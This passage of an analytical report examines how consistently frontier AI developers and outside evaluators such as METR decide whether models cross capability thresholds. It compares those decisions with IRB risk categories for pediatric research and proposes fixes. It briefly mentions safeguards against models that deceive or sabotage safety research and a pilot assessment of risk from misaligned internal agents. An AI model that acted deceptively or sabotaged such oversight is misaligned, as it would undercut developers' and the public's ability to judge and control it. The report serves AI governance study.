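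METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not give enough evidence to establish this. METR later updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report. A reviewer who sees only a developer's verdict would miss this kind of problem, since METR reached the same verdict for different reasons.

### Anthropic, METR and the factor of 2

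The disagreement over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is much better documented. The threshold was a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In the public version, as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic judged from its leading indicators that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. SiliconANGLE reported a further caveat about the threshold: "we are less confident in this assessment".

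Anthropic also wrote a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version as part of a wider investigation from August 12 to October 29. Its staff interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not try the models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research.

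METR published its conclusions on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the models as of July 15, the last day the risk report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The two findings are compatible, because such a threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

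In its second report, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. The benchmark estimates in the table use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one.

| Estimate | Made by | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicators, in the public August report | Anthropic | Less than 2 |
| One leading indicator, calculated from figures in the private report | METR | 1.97 |
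| Combined benchmark scores after October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | METR | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | METR | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgment about well-specified tasks in October 2026 | Most of the METR team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

(The 1.97 in the table has nothing to do with the identical result of the uplift trial.)

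Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a real danger if the worry is runaway progress, but it also means that evidence on this threshold becomes harder to publish as it becomes more important.

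Anthropic changed its description of the threshold twice in 15 days while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

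Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, was dated the day before. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A model can also meet the threshold by replacing all of the company's researchers, which Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. But someone who read only the system card could easily have thought the threshold had not yet been reached. Two days after the November 10 filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages, and the company was still "evaluating the implications".

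### How much of the dispute was about facts

More data could settle some of these questions, such as whether progress had really doubled. The answer depends partly on which models the analyst can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter response to METR, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding unreleased models made that explanation harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who guessed without those data could be far off. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

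The cause of the speed-up is also a factual question, though a harder one. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is less than a doubling but easily a "substantial" part of one.

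Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number. In informal polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This can be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence, explains how:

- If only the work on algorithms speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
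- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor.
- Doubling that progress therefore takes 4 times the labor, and tripling it takes 9 times.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. This is encouragingly close to 12, but the match shouldn't count for much, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the square root is an assumption. If progress grew with the cube root of labor instead, tripling progress would take 27 times the labor.

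Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest pace the company had sustained without much help from AI. If that pace had been 20% above METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. If AI was already helping a lot in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true speed-up is larger.

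METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks with gradable answers, while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities. A model could improve twice as fast at solving such tasks without improving as quickly at choosing which problem to work on.

The most important difference between METR and Anthropic was over how sure a developer has to be. They largely agreed on the facts. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR, like those at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR called a crossing plausible, and Anthropic had privately written much the same thing. They disagreed about what to tell the public when a model has probably not crossed a threshold but quite possibly has.

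In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. By that standard, finding it plausible that progress had more than doubled should have been enough to treat the research threshold as crossed in August 2026. Anthropic instead reported, with less confidence than before, that the research threshold had not been met. There may be good reasons to demand more certainty for one threshold than for the other, since the safeguards and dangers differ. But two reviewers with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions if they applied different standards.

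### Changes to the thresholds

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 and first applied its stricter Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy about which thieves Level 3 security had to stop. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider a state had compromised.

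Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Greenblatt objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute to meet its own requirement. The narrower standard may be more realistic, because a company cannot easily protect a model from skilled people who need access to it for their work, but those people are also among the most likely to be able to steal it. The timing makes the change hard to defend, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have met the old standard or delayed the model.

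The automated-research threshold changed more often. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. In February 2026 the company was struggling to rule out the lower level for Opus 4.6, and two weeks after admitting this it replaced the whole policy. By July, the threshold was met if a model could stand in for all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or if progress doubled.

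There were reasons for this besides escaping an awkward result. Anthropic was already writing sabotage reports whether or not a model had crossed the lower level, and that level may have been a poor indicator of danger. Its reason for the July revision, that steady progress is not a sign of runaway acceleration, was also plausible. When it revised the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, it explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

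Anthropic listed both revisions at the start of its August risk report. Because of these revisions, its February conclusion that a model had not crossed the research threshold is not directly comparable to its similar conclusion in August. Someone who compared only the conclusions would see no change in the danger, although Anthropic reported that its models had improved a great deal and that its confidence had fallen.

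Critics also thought some of the rewriting had not gone far enough. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the main threats still did not include cyberattacks. He understood the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought a developer has to deal with them in practice. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power to request an outside review of these reports, but it had not requested one for the August report.

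### Ratings of frameworks and the EU's categories

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a capability level at which the company would pause development.

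These scores measure what companies have written, and a company with a good document may still apply it badly. But the missing numbers help explain the dispute over the factor of 2. If Anthropic had stated how likely a threshold crossing had to be before it would act, it could have compared its private estimate with that figure.

The European Union's AI Act raises a similar classification problem for ordinary business software. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, sorted 106 AI systems using a draft of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not tell which category the other 40% belonged in. The share of high-risk systems in its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

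Suppose two reviewers agreed on every system that appliedAI found clear and each tossed a coin for the rest. They would agree on about 80% of the systems. Real reviewers might agree less often, because they might not find the same cases clear, or more often, because asking the company how it uses a system could settle some doubtful cases. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues had the same difficulty in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), for which they worked with experts in law and computer science to classify German AI products and projects. They estimated that the first draft of the Act would regulate only about 30% of the systems, but they often could not tell whether a provision applied.

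Neither of these percentages is an agreement rate, and both studies used drafts that lawmakers later changed. Among the decisions on frontier models, METR's review is the closest equivalent to sending one protocol to two boards, since METR and Anthropic judged the same models against the same threshold. But the two judgments were not independent, because METR's staff had read Anthropic's analysis and interviewed its researchers before reaching their own view.

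## Whether the record of review boards tells us about AI

For decades, hospitals taking part in the same study each had their own board review the research protocol. That is close to giving one AI model to several reviewers who cannot confer, which nobody appears to have done. The boards' record is useful evidence about AI if capability thresholds resemble the risk categories for research with children in the relevant ways.

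### Earlier comparisons with research ethics review

Writers on AI have drawn on research ethics review for years, mostly to ask whether AI should have its own review boards. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) studies committees that vet algorithms inside organizations, and describes institutional review boards (IRBs) as a "notably similar" approach. IEEE's *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks* recommends IRBs to companies because these boards have reduced ethical risks in medicine.

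In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) value review boards for their power to refuse. They treat review boards, nuclear inspections and export controls as evidence that a veto can work. They argue that without a veto, people may write an ethics statement instead of changing the decision.

Other writers point out that review boards look at a narrow set of harms. According to *ESR* (2021), which proposes a separate review of risks to society, American boards do not review most AI research because it studies algorithms rather than people. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that boards concentrate on direct effects on the people in a study and pay less attention to what others later do with the results. Boards do review health studies that use AI, but even for these, *Governing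 AI-driven health research* recommends adapting the committees.

Crawford (2023) objects to review and approval as an approach. Drawing on *From Oversight to Overkill*, a book by the physician Simon Whitney, he argues that review bodies grow steadily more cautious because they face no penalty for delaying benefits. He suggests considering legal liability instead. After a change in the law made American factories pay for injuries more readily, he writes, injury rates eventually fell by about 90%.

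Scott Alexander, who reviewed the same book on his blog, doubted that the government could impose review boards on AI companies. Doctors use the boards largely because federal funders, medical journals, hospitals and the FDA require them, and a company like OpenAI could do without all four. The government has since pressured AI companies in other ways. In June 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.

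In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell compare AI oversight with drug approval, a related area of medicine. They conclude that approval rules, "simplistically applied", would be a poor fit for frontier AI.

None of these works appears to use the pediatric risk categories or the surveys of how boards apply them. The argument below is therefore new, and nobody has yet criticized it in print. Unlike those works, it uses the record of review boards to forecast what will happen with AI thresholds, so it could be right even if review boards are a bad model for AI companies to copy.

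### The argument and its weak points

1. The risk categories for research with children depend on words such as "minor", and boards have no shared measure for applying them.
2. Competent reviewers put the same case in different categories.
3. The wording of the rules and the conditions in which boards work cause much of this disagreement, and incompetence does not explain most of it.
4. AI capability thresholds have similar wording, and the people who apply them work in similar conditions.
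5. Therefore, which side of a threshold an AI model falls on will depend partly on who decides.

Boards do not agree on which numbers to use to measure risk, and that is enough for premise 1. One could object that accident statistics give boards a measure of how risky daily life is, but the rule does not specify which activity to count or over what period, and there is no measure at all for a "minor increase".

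Premise 2 relies heavily on a telephone survey, and chairs answering alone may disagree more than full boards would. This objection doesn't apply to the cystic fibrosis study, which compared the decisions of real boards. A better objection is that reviewers often agree about easy cases, as when nine in ten boards gave the emergency-department study the same rating. The argument should therefore apply only to cases near a threshold.

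That restriction matters less for AI than for medicine. A simple blood draw on an 11-year-old will probably never become a borderline case, but AI models keep improving, so they will at some point be close to every threshold they reach. If a company releases a new model every two months, and its models take a year to go from clearly below a threshold to clearly above it, the company will face about six borderline decisions on that threshold alone.

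Incompetence is a serious alternative to the explanation in premise 3. Members of five boards did very badly on a short test of the rules, and AI companies could reasonably reply that their own specialists wrote the thresholds and know them thoroughly. However, the chairs' experience made no detectable difference to their answers in the 2002 survey, and they disagreed even when they knew a study's exact risk of death.

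Boards have little chance to learn from their mistakes, so even an intelligent and conscientious reviewer may not improve. In a comment that Alexander published, Whitney called the field "a largely data-free zone". He wrote that no national database records which proposals boards have rejected as abusive, and that he knew of no board that tried to keep count.

Premise 3, that the wording of the categories causes boards to disagree, is still the weakest of the four. The evidence for it is indirect, because nobody appears to have reworded a category and then measured whether boards agreed more. If the main cause were something specific to hospitals, the argument would be much weaker.

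One objection to premise 4 is that AI thresholds increasingly contain numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports several. The start-up Magic set its threshold for cyberattack partly at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's framework refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses a doubling of the rate of progress.

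Developers could also decide how they will interpret test results before they see them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks them to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. Two people who compare the same results with the same preset scores should reach the same conclusion.

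These measures help, but they are exceptions. Jackson and colleagues found that many cyber thresholds still depend on undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". They also note that OpenAI's first draft framework counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, and that the company later dropped this test for unknown reasons. Numerical thresholds are also hard to apply when the quantity is hard to estimate. Anthropic and METR agreed on a threshold of 2 but still struggled to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

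The companies' thresholds also differ from each other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same hacking ability could meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI asks what a model can do and Google DeepMind asks how much harm it adds. Two companies could therefore reach different verdicts even if each applied its own policy correctly.

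People who agree on a model's category may still disagree about what the category requires. OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of omitting safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, which the group believed a High rating required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

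Ordinary businesses have similar trouble with the European Union's AI Act. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify AI systems using a web tool based on the Act. Users struggled with terms such as "safety component", which the Act defines differently from some other European laws. Several also considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use, which often led them to the wrong category. In the larger of the study's two phases, 21 of 67 people reported difficulty with particular questions. But each person classified a different system, so the study could not measure agreement.

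The working conditions of review boards and AI evaluators are less alike than the wording of their standards. METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's models, while American boards may have had as little as eight minutes for a new protocol. AI developers also publish much more of their reasoning than boards do, so others can learn from it. Even after eleven weeks, though, METR's staff were unsure how to combine the evidence.

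The argument gives good reason to expect some inconsistency near AI thresholds, but no way to predict how much. The 36% agreement rate for the skin test comes from 175 review board chairs sorting one procedure into three categories, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI.

### How AI differs from research with children

Six differences affect how far the comparison holds. Some make inconsistent decisions less likely, but most make them more costly.

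| Research with children | Frontier AI | Is inconsistency more likely with AI? | Is it more costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a thousand boards | About five leading developers | Less likely | Yes |
| Boards are formally separate from the researcher | Companies judge their own models | More likely | Yes, because errors tend to be lenient |
| Daily life serves as a baseline | Catastrophe has no everyday baseline | More likely | Yes, because errors are harder to notice |
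| The harm falls on enrolled children | The harm can fall on anyone | More likely | Much more |
| Procedures stay the same for years | Models change within months | More likely | Less if the company can withdraw the model, more if it cannot |
| Boards compete little | Developers compete for customers and staff | Less likely in the long run | Yes, if they converge on a weak standard |

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI developers. So few developers can compare methods and settle differences far more easily than a thousand review boards can. But a board's decision usually affects the children in one study, while a developer's decision affects everyone its model could help or harm.

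Boards are less independent than their formal position suggests. A hospital's board reviews the work of the hospital's own doctors, and a clinical researcher quoted by Alexander said that small clinics hire commercial boards and can switch to another if reviews take too long. Still, researchers do not decide whether their own studies are approved. In AI, as a commentary in Fortune (August 2026) complained, the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing, so outsiders cannot know whether different companies assess risk consistently.

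Self-assessment could make decisions less consistent because companies have different amounts to lose. A company whose safeguards are ready loses little by placing a borderline model in the higher category, but one whose safeguards are months away could lose a great deal of business, which gives it a reason to read the same evidence more favorably. Outside review would reduce this problem. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Google proposal under which developers would submit models to an industry body up to thirty days before release.

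The lack of an everyday baseline is clearest in the work of Anterola and colleagues, who tried to translate the companies' thresholds into expected harm. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this harm by 5% would add $5 billion a year at the bottom of that range and $50 billion at the top. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

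This difference is easy to exaggerate, because review boards disagreed even with a baseline. But accident statistics at least let an outsider notice that the car-trip figure in the 2002 survey could not be right. A similar mistake about the chance of an engineered pandemic might go unnoticed until it was too late.

In research with children, the people at risk are known and their parents have given permission, but nobody asks permission from the people a terrorist might harm with a model's help. Their number has no obvious limit, and the risk to them depends on strangers' plans, which a developer cannot test. The boards that reviewed the smallpox vaccine trial faced a little of the same difficulty, because they had to judge the chance of an attack.

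Biosafety committees are a closer match than review boards on this point. According to *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, they oversee work with engineered genetic material and help protect the community and the environment as well as the researchers. We might learn more about AI from a study of how consistently these committees rate the same experiment than from another survey about skin tests.

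A lumbar puncture is much the same procedure today as it was in 1983, and the American rules on research with children have barely changed since then. Anthropic, by contrast, published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. Reviewers of AI models therefore have little time to develop shared habits before both the models and the thresholds change. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people often struggled to classify systems that had many functions or were still in development, and both are usually true of frontier models.

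Because AI changes rapidly, a company that misclassifies a model will soon have another chance to judge correctly with a newer one. If the misclassified model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also add safeguards later. Neither helps with a model that anyone can download or that a thief has copied, because nobody can recall it.

Commercial rivalry may eventually make companies' decisions more alike. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, the others face pressure to match it. Sahoo and colleagues describe the same process in military research, where institutions that refuse contracts fall behind those that accept them. Companies that agreed for this reason would appear consistent in a survey, but their agreement would not protect anyone. If Crawford is right that review boards become too cautious, they face the opposite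 pressure and may err in a different direction from AI companies.

### One lenient developer among five

Suppose five developers each have a model that is above a threshold, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it below. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Suppose that five hospitals each want to enroll 100 children in a study that is too risky, and that each hospital's board has the same 10% chance of wrongly approving it. On average, 50 of the 500 children will face too much risk, and their hospitals' boards will protect the other 450. A careful AI developer cannot protect people in this way, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. One lenient developer can therefore endanger everyone, including the customers of careful developers.

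The 10% error rate is only an illustration. With an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10%, and with an error rate of 20% it would be about 67%. The calculation also assumes that all five models are dangerous. A company whose model is far below the threshold adds little risk, however lenient it is.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because developers read each other's work, may use similar tests, and compete for the same customers. The table shows how different kinds of dependence change the result.

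| How the five decisions are related | At least one is wrong | All five are wrong | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| A shared flaw accounts for half of each developer's errors | 28% | 5% | 0.5 |
| All errors come from a shared flaw | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Independent at first, but after any error each of the others has a 50% chance of following | 41% | 3% | 1.3 |

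If developers share a flaw, such as a popular test that misses a dangerous ability, their errors tend to coincide. This lowers the chance that at least one developer goes wrong, but it makes a unanimous mistake thousands of times as likely as it would be if they decided independently. When all of them are wrong, no developer has a stricter verdict that might alert the others.

The last row shows the effect of competition, which is worse. One company places its model too low, and others that had judged correctly follow to avoid losing customers. The chance of a first mistake is still 41%, but the average number of wrongly placed models rises from 0.5 to about 1.3. Each developer ends up with an error rate of about 25%, even though its tests are just as good.

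## Ways to make AI threshold decisions consistent

### Numerical limits on risk

The most obvious fix is to replace words like "significant" with numbers, as regulators of other dangerous industries have done. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation rule under which the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

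Koessler and colleagues call these limits risk thresholds because they cap the likelihood of a harm of a given size, rather than what a model can do. They suggest that an AI company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds where the estimated risk would exceed that level. For most decisions, the company would still test the model's abilities, which is easier than estimating risk.

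This mainly addresses thresholds that are set too high or too low. A company that measures hacking and weapons risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths a year, can see if it is much stricter about one than the other. It also commits to a limit before it knows the result, so it has less room to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable.

People can still disagree about the number. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The number also needs a defined scope, since a limit on harm within 12 months, for example, would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Review boards have the same problem with the risks of "daily life", which could mean the risks of a day or a year of car travel.

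The main drawback is that decisions come to depend on weak estimates. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one safeguard, they suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate.

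### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues developed a calculation for comparing companies on a common scale. The expected harm from a type of attack is the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. An assessor calculates this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. The assessor multiplies this added harm by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers. Anterola and colleagues assume a factor of 2 for a model anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

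Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 200 times a year, and each success does $2 million of damage. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $4 million a year. One assessor thinks the model raises the success rate to 1.5%, which adds $2 million a year. Another thinks it raises the rate to 1.2%, which adds $0.8 million. If the threshold is $1 million of added harm a year, they put the model in different risk categories, even though they agree on the threshold, the formula and every other figure.

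Settling this with more data would take about 55 years at 200 attempts a year, because the usual statistical standards require about 11,000 attempts to tell a success rate of 1.2% from one of 1.5%.

How the company releases the model can make the disagreement irrelevant. The table assumes, for illustration, that restricting the model to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a tenth.

| Who can use the model | Factor | Added harm, first assessor | Added harm, second assessor | Same side of $1 million? |
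|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by download | 2 | $4 million | $1.6 million | Yes, above |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | $2 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Vetted customers | 0.1 | $0.2 million | $0.08 million | Yes, below |

Anterola and colleagues find the method workable for cyberattacks because researchers have data on real losses and a fairly realistic test of ability. In the test, a model has to break into and take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model this capable would add about $68 billion of harm a year, and that access for vetted customers would add about $0.3 billion. They compared these annual figures with the $1 billion figure in California's law, although the law applies that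 figure to a single incident.

The estimates rest largely on the researchers' assumptions, as they acknowledge. Their two ways of calculating the chance of taking over a company's network gave 60% and 8.4%, a far wider gap than the one between the two imaginary assessors. The dollar threshold also barely separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion a year in damage, mostly through common crimes such as phishing and email fraud.

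Anterola and colleagues considered a numerical threshold premature for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks are too rare to check estimates of their number, success rate or death toll against experience. They also found no test that covers the whole process, remains hard for the best models and has been validated by several groups. Before setting a threshold, they would want experts to estimate how much AI helps with the steps that now hold attackers back, and to state how uncertain those estimates are.

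Automated AI research has no record of past harm to start from, so one proposal is to measure the speed of progress instead. A company would cross the threshold if its models' combined benchmark scores rose at least five times as fast as their earlier trend for at least three months. Its proponents argue that this can match Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, because going twice as fast for a year and going five times as fast for three months both add one extra year of progress.

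In a trial of the test, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 16. This 2.7-fold speedup is well below the threshold.

The calculation is simple and uses published scores, but the two thresholds are not really equivalent. If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year, it would gain 1.7 extra years of progress without crossing the proposed threshold. Companies may find this threshold easy to accept as a common minimum because it is so high. The test also does not show that AI caused the acceleration, though Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress could be a concern whatever its cause.

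### Shared tests

If reviewers disagree because they test models differently, they can agree to use the same test. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing limit and a preset number of attempts. The computing limit matters because giving models ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59%.

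One rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero. It was meant to stop the result from depending on one lucky attempt, but with the type of interval chosen, a single success always meets the requirement. If a model's true success rate is 5% and two teams make ten attempts each, each team has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and they reach the same verdict only about 52% of the time. With 50 attempts each, they agree about 86% of the time. A shared test therefore needs many attempts as well as fixed rules.

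Evaluators also have to score results the same way. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it warned that the result depended heavily on its scoring choices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access to a company's systems.

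Another way to make results comparable is to have the same assessor evaluate every company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Using a single assessor removes differences between assessors, but a flaw in METR's method could bias all four assessments in the same way.

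Shared tests also go out of date. By mid-2026 the best models were solving about 93% of the tasks in one well-known hacking test, so it could no longer distinguish between them.

### Fixed definitions and published precedents

A company can reduce disagreement about wording by defining its terms before it tests a model. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows the problem with waiting. Anterola and colleagues report that in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" gave significant help to people working on such weapons, if the wording was read literally. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's reading may be more sensible, but someone who had only the policy could have reached the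 opposite verdict.

Companies also need to explain later changes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a version of their review of twelve companies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

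Definitions fixed in advance can miss new dangers, which is one reason Anthropic gave for abandoning predefined tests. A company could keep some flexibility by allowing tests added later to move a model into a higher category but not a lower one. This would work only if the company fixed the meaning of its terms, since otherwise it could reinterpret an unwelcome result.

Because no definition covers every case, companies could publish short accounts of their borderline decisions, giving the main evidence, the category they chose and why. A reviewer deciding whether a model's help was "significant" could then compare it with help that earlier reviewers had judged. Pediatric researchers have asked for similar summaries of studies referred for federal review, but nobody appears to have measured whether precedents make review boards or AI evaluators agree more often.

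Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But a precedent is useful only while the threshold stays the same, and Anthropic's research threshold changed between its first two reports. Other companies can also follow a lenient precedent, and some of the evidence behind a decision may be too dangerous to publish.

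### A second reviewer who does not know the first verdict

A company could give the same evidence to a second team, which would choose a category and write down its reasons before learning what the first team decided. If the two teams disagreed, their reasons would show whether they had read the threshold differently or estimated the model's abilities differently. METR's review of Anthropic was not blind in this way.

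Suppose each of two teams has a 10% chance of missing a model that is above a threshold, and the company uses the higher category if either team asks for it. If the teams make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss the model is 1%. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each team has a 10% chance of placing a safe model too high, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. Both figures would be closer to 10% if the teams relied on the same flawed test.

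Blind review would also show how often teams agree on AI threshold decisions, which is currently missing, but measuring this precisely would take many cases. If two teams agreed on 15 out of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for their true agreement rate would be about 51% to 91%. Companies could get results sooner by sending out old cases with the names and verdicts removed, as long as the reviewers did not recognize the models.

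The reviewers need expertise and access to confidential information, so this would be expensive. It would make the most sense for borderline models, but if the company alone decided which models were borderline, it could leave out the ones it had misjudged. An outsider could choose a few other models at random to review as well.

### Choosing the higher category when the evidence is unclear

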